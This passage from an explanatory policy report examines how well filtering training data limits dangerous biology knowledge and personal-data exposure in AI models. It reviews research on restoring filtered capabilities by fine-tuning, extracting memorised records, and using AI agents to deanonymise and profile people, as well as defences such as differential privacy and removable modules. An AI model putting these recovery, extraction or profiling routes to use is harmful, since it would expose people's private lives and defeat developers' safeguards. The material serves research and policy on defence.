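The same labels undermine the third premise, because anyone who wants the removed proteins can use them to find those proteins. The sequences are already in the format the model was trained on, so there are no papers to choose or rewrite. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimate because most of what an attacker would need is in the public domain. As a precaution, they withheld their models, filtered and removed datasets, and fine-tuning code, but the original sequences remain available to everyone.

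Lack of skill is still an obstacle for attackers, but a shrinking one. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering an open biological model slows or deters attackers without blocking them, and that language models can now help people undo the filtering. The fourth premise is also doubtful, since the original, unfiltered ESM-2 is free to download.

### Controlling the data instead

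If public data make recovery easy, governments could try to keep the most sensitive data from becoming public. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Maiwald co-wrote both this proposal and the protein study.

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | No restrictions |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of use |
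| 2 | Measured traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users |
| 3 | Measured traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | Measurements of variants more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance, in a secure environment |

The higher levels cover measurements of what viruses do, rather than sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that these measurements contribute most to dangerous abilities, because cells and organisms are too complex for a model to predict from a genome alone how easily a virus will spread. The measurements are also expensive and require expertise to produce, while computing power is widely available.

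In a secure environment, researchers send their code to the data and take away only results that a reviewer has checked. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. For the most hazardous data, the rules would also stop researchers from taking away the weights of a model trained on that data.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to be specific enough that scientists rarely have to argue about what they cover. They also propose guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal and an exemption for data on serious ongoing outbreaks. If the controls worked, developers could release open models with less worry, because attackers would lack the data needed to fine-tune them.

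The proposal would not have prevented the attack that Maiwald and colleagues tested, because it covers only newly created data and the attack used sequences that were already public. It could still matter for new kinds of measurement and for virus families that scientists have not yet studied closely. Maiwald and colleagues find the weak transfer between families encouraging, because a model without data on one family could not easily learn about it from the others. However, Wei and colleagues' results suggest that restricting data on a single species would achieve little if data on its close relatives stayed public. The rules would then have to cover at least a whole genus, which would also restrict more harmless research.

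The division into levels is also untested. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict how well viruses function from sequences alone. If sequence data are enough, the framework is wrong to emphasize measurements and needs revision. Stricter control of sequences would be much harder to justify, because vaccine developers and public health agencies depend on them.

Scientists would bear much of the burden. Committees that control access to human genetic data in the United States can take months to answer a request, and researchers have complained of arbitrary decisions that are hard to appeal. Secure environments are expensive, and their operators have not shown that they can handle training large AI models. Some of the proposed tools barely exist yet. For example, it may be impossible to keep sensitive data hidden throughout a research project even from the people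 who run the computers.

Every country with major biological laboratories would eventually have to adopt similar rules, because a dataset published in one is available in all. Restricting data also makes models harder to assess. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that when only a company or government can inspect the data, outsiders cannot easily judge what a model trained on them can do.

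## Personal data: facts small enough to fit in a prompt

A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, as much as 17 letters of DNA, so anyone who has the number can easily put it in a prompt for a model that never saw it in training. But someone who asks a chatbot for a stranger's phone number doesn't have it. An attacker who fine-tunes a protein model on viral sequences already has the missing data and wants the model's skill in using it, whereas an attacker seeking personal data usually wants the data itself. For personal data, the question is therefore whether the model can produce it without being given it.

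Suppose someone asks a chatbot where a particular nurse lives. The model might repeat an address it memorised in training. It might infer her neighbourhood from clues, such as her posts complaining about a tram line. Or it might search the web for her address. Removing her address from the training data prevents the first but has little effect on the other two.

### How models memorise records

Each time a phone number appears in the training text, training adjusts the weights to make its digits more probable. This effect is usually too weak for the number to be recovered from the model, but some numbers can be. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and checked 1,800 passages that looked memorized against its training data. More than 600 were word-for-word copies, and some contained people's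 names, phone numbers and email addresses. A random guess at a ten-digit number is right one time in ten billion, so chance can't explain a correct one.

Larger models memorise more, and repetition matters a great deal. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. If the rate grows as a power of the number of copies, then

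10ᵃ = 1,000, so a = 3

Halving the number of copies would then cut the rate to an eighth. Removing duplicates therefore became one of the first privacy measures for language models, and it helps even when incomplete. However, software that looks for repeated passages won't detect that twenty differently worded pages all contain the same phone number.

### Finding personal data in billions of files

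A developer can also search for personal details and mask or delete them. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, checked how well this had worked for DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned web images downloaded about two million times. The dataset's developers ran a face detector on it, and the standard download script blurs every face the detector found. In the developers' own tests, the detector found 90.5% of faces, and 75.9% of what it flagged were faces. A commercial detector did somewhat better, with 93.8% and 86.1%.

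The auditors downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset and estimate from this sample that the detector missed faces in at least 100 million images of the full dataset. They also found credit cards, passports, driving licences and US social security numbers, and estimate that at least 136,000 images show the résumés of people with a public presence online. Users can also turn off the blurring with a simple setting, and anyone can locate the faces using the file that lists where the script should blur.

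Personal details in text were harder to detect. The auditors used a standard Microsoft tool to search the captions and any writing inside the images. It reported names in 3.3 million of the sample's images, but many of its detections were wrong, and it labeled random strings of digits as account numbers. The auditors checked flagged items by hand before counting them, which nobody could do for billions of files.

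Even with a perfect name detector, the developer would have to decide whose names to remove. About 113,000 items in the sample mention celebrities, most often Donald Trump. Removing every name would also remove much of recent history, while keeping the names of public figures requires a rule for who counts as one. The same name can also be harmless in one place and sensitive in another. One caption named a high school student at an event for queer students. It came from a news article for which the student had agreed to be interviewed, but the student had presumably not agreed to appear in a training set.

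Filters seem to do much better on uniform documents. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier (2026) describes an experiment with fifteen detectors on hospital texts and concludes that replacing patients' identifying details has become very safe if enough detectors work together. Three detectors that each miss 10% of names would together miss only 0.1% if their mistakes were independent, but in practice detectors tend to miss the same unusual names, and their false alarms add up. Hospitals can accept these errors in a few thousand reports more easily than a developer can across the whole web.

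### Exposing one person's data by removing another's

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence about what happens to records that a filter misses. The researchers inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned several models on that text. Most experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. The researchers then gave each model 25,000 short prompts from ordinary web pages and searched its answers for the addresses.

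In one experiment, researchers deleted every address that had appeared in the model's answers, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data, and repeated the same prompts. The new model produced addresses that the previous one had not. New addresses stopped appearing after four rounds of deletion. To account for chance variation in training, the researchers also trained five models on the unchanged data, and these exposed fewer new addresses. The addresses that emerged after a deletion had already been unusually easy for the first model to predict, so they had apparently been close to memorised all along.

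Adding some people's addresses to the training data also made models more likely to produce other people's. A model fine-tuned on the full set of addresses produced 283 of them, while one fine-tuned on half the set produced 57. Part of the increase came from addresses that were in both sets. In the most extreme case, a model produced about 7.5 times as many of the original addresses after others were added. Some of the matches may have been guesses, because addresses at one company tend to follow a pattern and the researchers counted any address that appeared in both the answers and the training data.

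These results suggest that removing most personal data lowers the total risk but may raise it for some people whose records remain. A developer who removes one person's data on request therefore needs to test whether the new model reveals anyone else's.

A model can also reveal a record later in training. Borkar and colleagues found addresses that a model did not produce soon after training on them but did produce after more training on other text, which usually contained similar names. When the researchers removed the text with matching names and repeated that stage of training, the model no longer produced 167 of 177 such addresses. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer records could thus expose people whose data the model was trained on much earlier.

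### Records the model never saw

All of these addresses had been in the training data. Fine-tuning on other text can strengthen a model's weak memory of a record, much as fine-tuning on unrelated examples restores knowledge that unlearning only suppressed. It cannot recover a random number that no training text contained or implied, because neither the model nor the new data has any information about it. The chance of producing the number stays at one in ten billion per attempt, however long the training lasts. Fine-tuning on the number itself would work, but whoever did this would already need to have the number.

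This makes an arbitrary identifier one of the best things to filter. Unlike a Spanish story or a viral protein, it has nothing closely related in the kept data from which a model could learn it. Many personal details are less arbitrary. A model that has never seen a person's work email address may still produce it if it knows the person's name, their employer and the employer's usual email format.

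### Differential privacy

A developer who filters personal data can't promise anything about the records that the filter missed. Differential privacy does offer such a promise, and it is the only formal guarantee available against memorisation. It limits how much any single record can change the finished model. A training procedure M is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

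for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. S is any set of outcomes, such as all the models that answer a certain question correctly. The number ε sets how far one record can shift the probability of an outcome, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. To achieve this, developers cap the effect of each record on every adjustment of the weights, then add enough random noise to hide what is left.

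Suppose a training passage gives the four-digit code to someone's front door. A model trained without the passage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the code. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so training on the passage raises that chance to at most 7.4 in 10,000, plus δ. The code remains nearly as safe as if the passage had never been there, even though no filter found it.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes the largest step so far towards using this in practice, a model with one billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Its guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in ten billion. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly two pages of text, and not a person. If the door code appears in k sequences, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). For the example above, that gives:

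| Sequences containing the code | Highest possible chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 | No limit |

These are worst cases, and the real chance may be far lower. But the guarantee provides little assurance for anyone whose details appear on many pages, so removing duplicates still matters.

The noise also makes the model worse. Google compares VaultGemma's abilities to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma answered about 11% of the questions in a standard trivia test, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. The two models differ in other ways, but a large loss on trivia is to be expected, because training that prevents a model from memorising private facts found in only one document also prevents it from memorising public ones that are just as rare.

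Developers can save compute by applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning. The VaultGemma team warns that this gives a false sense of security, because it protects the fine-tuning data but not anything the model memorised in pretraining.

Differential privacy also, by design, allows a model to learn whatever it could have learned from other records. A model can still learn which tram lines serve which neighbourhoods and use that to work out where the nurse lives.

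### Inferring what nobody wrote down

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of inference in *Beyond Memorization*, using comments by 520 Reddit users. They asked language models to guess details such as each user's location, income and sex. GPT-4 was right 85% of the time on its first guess and 95% of the time within three guesses, at about a hundredth of the cost of human labour. In one of their examples, a commuter mentions waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers associate with Melbourne.

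*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a later system, AutoProfiler, in which four AI agents jointly profile the owner of a pseudonymous account. The system extracted personal attributes with 85 to 92% accuracy.

Filtering personal data out of the training set doesn't prevent this inference, because the user pastes the commuter's comment into the prompt. The model supplies a fact about traffic in Melbourne, which isn't personal data and which many users want it to know. To prevent the inference, a developer would have to remove the geography, slang and social patterns that connect clues to conclusions. Images allow similar inferences. According to Hong and colleagues, models trained on CommonPool with blurred faces could still guess people's race and gender much better than chance, perhaps from clues outside the face or from faces that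 the detector missed.

### Recognising a writer by style

Inferring who wrote an anonymous text does depend on personal data in training, because the model has to recognise how a particular person writes. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested this on about 15,000 peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so no model could have memorised them. Without web access or a list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 55% of them. It also identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

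Results varied widely between models. A Chinese news report on the study, *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026), gives 48.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 22.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Guessing at random from a complete list of the 3,342 reviewers would have been right about 0.03% of the time.

Accuracy depended on how much of an author's writing the model had seen in pretraining. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports a similar result from an informal test, in which Claude Opus 4.7 named the journalist Kelsey Piper as the author of unpublished 150-word passages but could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

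Curation could help here. If a developer removed everything a person had published, the model would probably stop recognising that person's style. The evidence is indirect, since outside researchers can't retrain a commercial model without one author's work. But the people at risk are those who have written a lot, so protecting all of them would mean removing a large part of the signed text on the web. Even then, a user who already suspects someone could paste samples of that person's writing into the prompt and ask for a comparison.

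### Looking the person up

A model with a search tool doesn't need to have seen a person's data in training to identify them. Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then asked an AI agent to identify the user. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that people who openly link their accounts are easier to find than most, so the success rate for ordinary pseudonymous users should be lower.

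The researchers also tested whether such methods would work when very few accounts have a match to find. They split Reddit users' histories into two halves and had a system of language models match them up. They calculated that the system would still find 9% of the true matches at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. The test was too small to confirm this. Among ten million accounts, 1,000 would have a match and the system would find 90 of them, so 90% precision would allow only ten wrong identifications, or one per million accounts. The test included just 5,000 accounts without a match. If the system wrongly named someone for one account in 5,000, it would produce about 2,000 false identifications alongside the 90 correct ones.

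*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on what training data contribute. Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people, left out the names, and asked models to identify each person with and without web search. Three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% from memory alone, while the best models with search identified 47% to 48%. Of the three, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash were more confident with search. Kimi K3 gave a confident answer for 39.4% of interviews with search and 12.3% without it, and more than 93% of its confident answers were right in both cases. DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident without search. It made far fewer guesses but was confident in 60.5% of them, compared with 14.9% with search, and its confident guesses were wrong more often than with search.

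Perfect filtering could take away at most roughly the 15% to 28% from those models, and only if they had no search tool. With search, the agent could find much of the same information online. When the right person appeared anywhere in the search results, the models identified them in more than 88% of cases. Everyone in this test had public web pages, so the figures again overstate the risk to people who have left few traces.

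The most recent study, *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), had agents answer intrusive questions about consenting volunteers using only sources that anyone can query online. The agents matched professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read a full dossier on themselves gave a median estimate of 30 hours for the human work it represented. According to a Chinese news article, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), 89 volunteers rated their dossiers, which cost about $100 each, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them. In one dossier, comparing the dates of two relationships revealed an affair.

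Curating the training data differently could not have prevented this, because the agents search the live web, including pages that appeared after training ended. They also combine facts that are harmless separately, so removing any single record might not have protected the volunteer. Filtering helps keep a model's ordinary users from stumbling on a stranger's phone number, but someone determined to find a person can use any capable model with a search tool.

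### Protecting the text instead

People can instead try to change what the agent reads, but removing names is not enough. In a sample of interviews that Wen and Li's models had been able to identify, 85.3% were still identified by at least one model after software had masked the names of people, places and organisations. Replacing revealing details with false ones halved the average success rate, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

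More careful rewriting does better. The method in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) first chooses which details to hide, then rewrites the text around them. It led to fewer identifications than the other methods that lack a formal guarantee and kept 72% to 76% of the text's usefulness. But several rewriting tools made almost no difference in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), which used conversations from more than 25,000 people to test whether an AI company could tell which of its users had written an anonymous prompt.

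Developers can also instruct a model not to identify people. In Wen and Li's tests, this cut accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the agent had already found it during its search. Such instructions are a form of suppression, and they work only while the developer or a cooperative operator controls them. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably block such searches, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

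### Does a model contain personal data?

These distinctions matter in law because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in whatever form a company holds them. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Hong and colleagues point out that, unlike California's privacy law, the GDPR does not exempt public information. A company that scrapes the web for training data therefore needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest.

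The GDPR also gives people the right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their data. A developer can easily delete a record from a dataset, but according to Bogen and colleagues, it is still disputed whether the right extends to a model trained on that dataset. If it does, the surest way to comply is to train a new model without the record, and a developer with many users could face thousands of such requests. Borkar and colleagues' results show that the new model might also expose somebody else's data.

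In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data, because its weights hold only statistical relations between fragments of words. On this view, people can demand the correction or deletion of what a chatbot says about them, but not of anything in the model itself. Even Borkar and colleagues, who study memorisation, claim only that a model can sometimes generate its training data, not that it "contains" a copy.

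The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities have to decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

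- The likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, is also insignificant.

The GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model, although it still applies to any personal data that users type in. If a model isn't anonymous, every company that deploys it needs its own legal basis, and unlawful training may make the deployment unlawful too. Under the opinion, the choice of sources, filtering, differential privacy and tests of resistance to extraction all count as relevant evidence of whether a model is anonymous. Curation therefore has a clear legal use, even though it does little to stop inference or search.

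The anonymity test is harder to pass for an open-weight model. Fine-tuning is cheap, so it is arguably among the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Borkar and colleagues showed that further training can bring out records that earlier tests missed. A developer who tests only the released model may therefore have weak evidence that it is anonymous.

Courts have since disagreed about a similar question in copyright law, whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of the pictures it was trained on, because it did not store them. A week later, a Munich court held that song lyrics an OpenAI model had memorised were reproduced in the model. The Munich court had evidence that simple prompts returned the lyrics nearly word for word, the kind of evidence the Board's test requires. Neither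 case decides whether weights are personal data.

The EU's definition of personal data is changing. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's highest court ruled that data with the names replaced by codes are personal data only for organisations that have reasonable means of identifying the people. Two months later, the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR, along with clearer permission to train AI on personal data under the legitimate-interest rule.

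Under an approach based on reasonable means, whether data counts as personal depends partly on how much time and money it takes to identify someone. A set of anonymous interviews may have fallen outside the law when identifying one speaker took an investigator several days. If an AI agent can do it for a few dollars, the same interviews may now count as personal data.

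## What a developer can promise on the strength of curation

A developer who filters a dataset can describe what the filter removed, but customers and regulators usually want to know what people can do with the finished model. Evidence about filtering could support four promises about that, listed from strongest to weakest.

| Promise | Evidence needed | Open-weight model | Closed-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
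| The model cannot do it | Every kind of attack fails | Only for arbitrary facts | For arbitrary facts, and little else if users can supply documents |
| Restoring it costs at least a stated amount | Attacks with rising budgets, including the cost of data | For some knowledge, until someone shares a restored copy | Yes, if the developer controls fine-tuning |
| An unskilled user will not get it by asking | Many failed prompts, using the tools customers have | Only for the original copy | Yes for some knowledge, especially with screening |
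| The model adds little to what is already available | Comparison with other models and search engines | Yes, if substitutes are as good | Yes, if substitutes are as good |

### "The model cannot do it"

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A developer can base one on the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. According to O'Brien and colleagues, researchers can support this claim by tampering with the model in many ways and showing that the ability never appears. This test has a margin of safety for a closed model, because testers can alter the weights and customers cannot. An open model has no such margin, since anyone can repeat the testers' attacks and then try harder.

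Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous. The developer of an open model therefore shouldn't say the model "cannot" do something people could teach it. The exception is an arbitrary fact, such as the code to a stranger's front door. Nobody can train the code into the model without already having it, so a promise that the model cannot reveal it can hold for both open and closed models, if the filter found every copy and the model can't look the code up.

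For most other capabilities, even the developer of a closed model has to account for information that customers put in the prompt. The filtered biology models knew little about the removed subject but could still answer questions about it when given an abstract. Their developer could say that the models did not know the answers, but not that they were unable to give them.

### "Restoring it costs at least this much"

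For an open model, the most important promise is that restoring a withheld capability will cost at least a certain amount, but tests can support it only indirectly. If testers restore a capability for $50, it costs $50 or less, while a failed $50 attempt shows only that their method doesn't work at that price. Neither result establishes a minimum, because someone may find a cheaper method. The developer can truthfully say that testers with a stated amount of money, data and skill did not restore the capability.

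The estimate also depends heavily on the price of data. Suppose a developer estimates $20,000 for data and $100 for computing, in line with O'Brien and colleagues' figures. If someone then posts a suitable dataset online, the cost falls by more than 99%, although the model hasn't changed. The developer should state the two costs separately and date the estimate.

Once one attacker restores a filtered model's missing capability and shares the result, everyone else can download it instead of repeating the work. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

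The developer of a closed model can avoid this by not offering fine-tuning, or can inspect the data that customers upload. Inspection is imperfect, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers bypassed a model's safeguards through a company's own fine-tuning service.

### "An unskilled user will not get it by asking"

To support this promise, testers try many prompts and count the successes. Suppose they try n prompts and none succeeds. With 95% confidence, the chance of success per try, r, is no higher than the value that solves

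(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

The same equation gives the number of tries an attacker with success rate r needs for a 95% chance of success. So if 1,000 test prompts all fail, the developer can say that a user who asks in similar ways would need at least about 1,000 tries to reach that chance.

This is less reassuring for a popular product. After 1,000 failures, r could still be as high as 0.3%, which would give someone who tries ten times about a 3% chance of success. At that rate, if a million people each tried ten times, about 30,000 of them would succeed.

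Filtering alone doesn't support this promise for pictures of children, since a dozen prompts were enough to get one from a filtered model. It comes closer for biology, where the filtered language models scored near chance when the answer options were hidden. But those models had no search tool, and a developer has to test the product as customers receive it, including any search tool and document uploads.

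The developer of an open model can make promises only about the copy it released. An unskilled user can download a version that someone more skilled has altered. Creţu and colleagues add that some web services now personalise image models in one click.

### "The model adds little to what is already available"

Testing this promise requires giving people the same tasks with the new model, with existing models and with a search engine. A weak model may pass without any filtering, so filtering contributes only if the unfiltered version would have been more useful than the alternatives.

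The promise also becomes easier to keep as the alternatives become more dangerous. If each new model may be 5% more useful for a harmful task than the one before, ten releases in a row produce an increase of

1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.63

or 63%, though every developer kept the promise. Comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date would prevent this drift.

### The price of switching

If people can download an unfiltered model of similar strength, they have no reason to restore a filtered one. Let R be the cost of restoring the capability and S the cost of switching to a substitute, including any loss of quality. Someone who wants the capability has to pay only the smaller of the two:

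min(R, S)

If R is $20,000 and S is an hour of downloading, the filter delays an attacker by an hour, and doubling R would not lengthen the delay. The filtered biology models are in this position, since several popular open models of similar size perform better on the removed subject than even their unfiltered counterpart.

A substitute doesn't have to match the filtered model in every respect. Someone could ask an older, unfiltered model for the missing facts and paste them into the prompt of a newer, filtered model that reasons better. The older model may get some of them wrong, but the experiments with abstracts suggest the filtered model would use whatever it was given.

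Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If open developers don't filter their training data, filtering a capability out of a leading closed model may keep it from people for only about that long. The closed developer can still promise that its own product won't supply the capability, but not that people won't be able to get it elsewhere.

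Nobody has published a count of how many open developers filter training data for safety. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all release open models, had mentioned doing so by 2025, as had Anthropic. Their list includes no Chinese company, although Casper and colleagues describe DeepSeek's R1 as close to the frontier. Companies missing from the list may filter without saying so. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report covering the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, finds that safety practices differ greatly between developers and that there is no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

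One reply is that substitutes exist because developers choose to release them, and those choices can change. Full agreement would be hard to reach by chance. If ten developers can each train a strong open model and each independently has a 90% chance of filtering it, the chance that all ten do is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A common standard would help by making developers' decisions about filtering less independent. Partial agreement is useful too, because if the developers of the three strongest open models filter their training data, the best substitute is the fourth strongest. Older unfiltered models will remain available, but they will fall further behind newer ones.

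Shared filters would make agreement easier. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtering code, and Casper and colleagues list several open datasets whose developers released their filtering procedures. A small company could reuse this work instead of repeating it. But every company using the same filter would miss the same documents.

### Modules that a developer can remove

Filtering training data withholds the same knowledge from every user. A developer who wants vaccine researchers to have a model that knows virology, and the public to have one that doesn't, needs to train two models. Each further combination of subjects requires another. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce all the versions in one training run, using gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

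A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer contains a large block of weights. GRAM adds several small blocks beside the large one, with one for each sensitive subject. These are the modules. The output of the combined blocks is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

Here h is the input, E₁ is the large core block, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

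When the model trains on a virology paper, its virology module is on and always learns from the paper, while the rest of the network (the core) learns from it only some of the time. On ordinary text, the core always learns, and training occasionally switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module and keep the rest.

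Roland and colleagues tested this in a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The text on these four subjects totaled 1% as much as the general data. They compared five versions of the model, one with no modules and four with one module each, against five models trained on separately filtered data. GRAM closely matched filtering in both the capabilities it kept and those it removed, using a fifth of the training compute.

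Four modules allow 16 combinations. With all four on, the model did about as well on each subject as it did with only that subject's module on. The researchers also tried the simpler method of training a separate LoRA adapter for each subject on top of a filtered model. A single adapter worked about as well as a module, but performance generally fell when several adapters were active.

GRAM has a clearer advantage over filtering when many documents have no label. In one test, Roland and colleagues labelled only half the training data. Filtering left the unlabelled documents in, so the model learned the unwanted subjects from them. The filtered model predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. This is probably because, once labelled papers have taught a module some virology, unlabelled virology papers also change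 mainly that module. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect directly in their earlier method, which reserves part of the existing network instead of adding modules.

The method needed about 5 to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance, but its removal of biology knowledge was about as durable as filtering. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, about seven times the 13 million needed after a standard unlearning method.

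The evidence that GRAM is durable is weaker. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on about half a million tokens, compared with 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. They tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that removal became more effective and harder to undo as models grew, for both GRAM and filtering. But they used the same amount of fine-tuning data at every size, so the larger models faced a proportionally smaller attack. They also trained the two largest sizes only once and measured loss rather than whether the models could do useful work.

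They also do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot. They add that if a dangerous subject overlaps too much with a useful one, there may be no way to separate the two cleanly.

### Opening the missing material to trusted users

Modules let a developer make different promises to different customers. The developer could leave the virology module out of the public version but provide it to an approved laboratory. Roland and colleagues connect this to the principle of least privilege in computer security, which gives each user only the permissions their task requires.

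A developer could get a similar result by giving trusted users a database of sensitive documents, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. This is easier to run than a set of modules because the developer can add a new paper without further training, withdraw access immediately and record which documents each customer opened. But a model that reads about a subject for the first time in the prompt may understand it less well than one that learned it in training. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that adding a subject after pretraining may work less well than including it from the start, which would favour modules for experts.

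Both approaches depend on trusting the right people, and they work only while the developer controls the sensitive part. Roland and colleagues suggest that the developer of an open model could delete the sensitive modules before release, but anyone who obtained a deleted module could put it back. Each module in their 800-million-parameter model has about 49 million weights, which would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Switching a module fully on restores the capability to about the level of an ordinary model. A developer would therefore have to guard the modules as carefully as the documents used to train them.

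Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive cybersecurity, which use much of the same knowledge. For subjects like these, it may be easier to decide who gets the knowledge than to define which part of it is harmful.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely check these promises. Casper and colleagues note that the reports companies publish with their models often omit how much data they filtered and how much computing they spent on it. One study they cite found a filter ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss, but without those details it is difficult to tell whether the filter was too weak or the subject too hard to separate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers also vary widely in how much they share about other safeguards.

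Creţu and colleagues point out that neither researchers nor policymakers have agreed on what "filtering" means. A company that says it filtered for child safety may have removed only known illegal images, or it may have removed every picture of a child, and these filters have very different effects.

To judge a promise, an outsider would need to know how the developer defined the category and how much it removed at each stage of training. They would also need the results of attacks, the amount of data and computing those attacks used, and the scores of a comparable unfiltered model. Training a second leading model for comparison would be extremely expensive. A developer could instead train pairs of small models, one filtered and one unfiltered, at several sizes and use them to estimate the effect of filtering at full size. Roland and colleagues did this up to 5 billion parameters, but warn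 that they have not checked whether the trend continues in the largest models.

O'Brien and colleagues reported how their filter worked, how much it removed and what effect it had. A company could disclose the same things without releasing the removed documents. Companies do have some reason for secrecy, because a detailed description of those documents could guide someone who wants to collect them.

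### What reports and laws ask for

Recent recommendations treat filtering as one safeguard among several. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) reviews five practices: filtering before pretraining, further training afterwards, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before deployment. It sets out priorities for research and collaboration on each. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists filtering and unlearning as ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.

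*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release for open models, with the degree of openness depending on a rigorous risk assessment. This would suit a promise about how hard a withheld capability is to recover, because a developer could release weights more openly when realistic attacks had failed to recover it. Casper and colleagues also recommend research on staged release, in which a developer offers limited access first and watches for problems before publishing the weights.

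In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the UK government asks developers to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if those safeguards are not in place. Filtering is hard to use this way because a developer may learn that a model has crossed a threshold only after training it, when it is too late to filter the data. Casper and colleagues warn that a faulty filter may also go unnoticed until the end of a long training run. A removable module makes it easier to decide late, but only if the developer anticipated which subject might need to be removed.

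Under both the EU's new rules on sexual imagery and its data protection law, filtering training data counts in a developer's favour, but what people can get from the finished model matters more, and the developer still has to show what that is.

### A natural first step, or a false assurance

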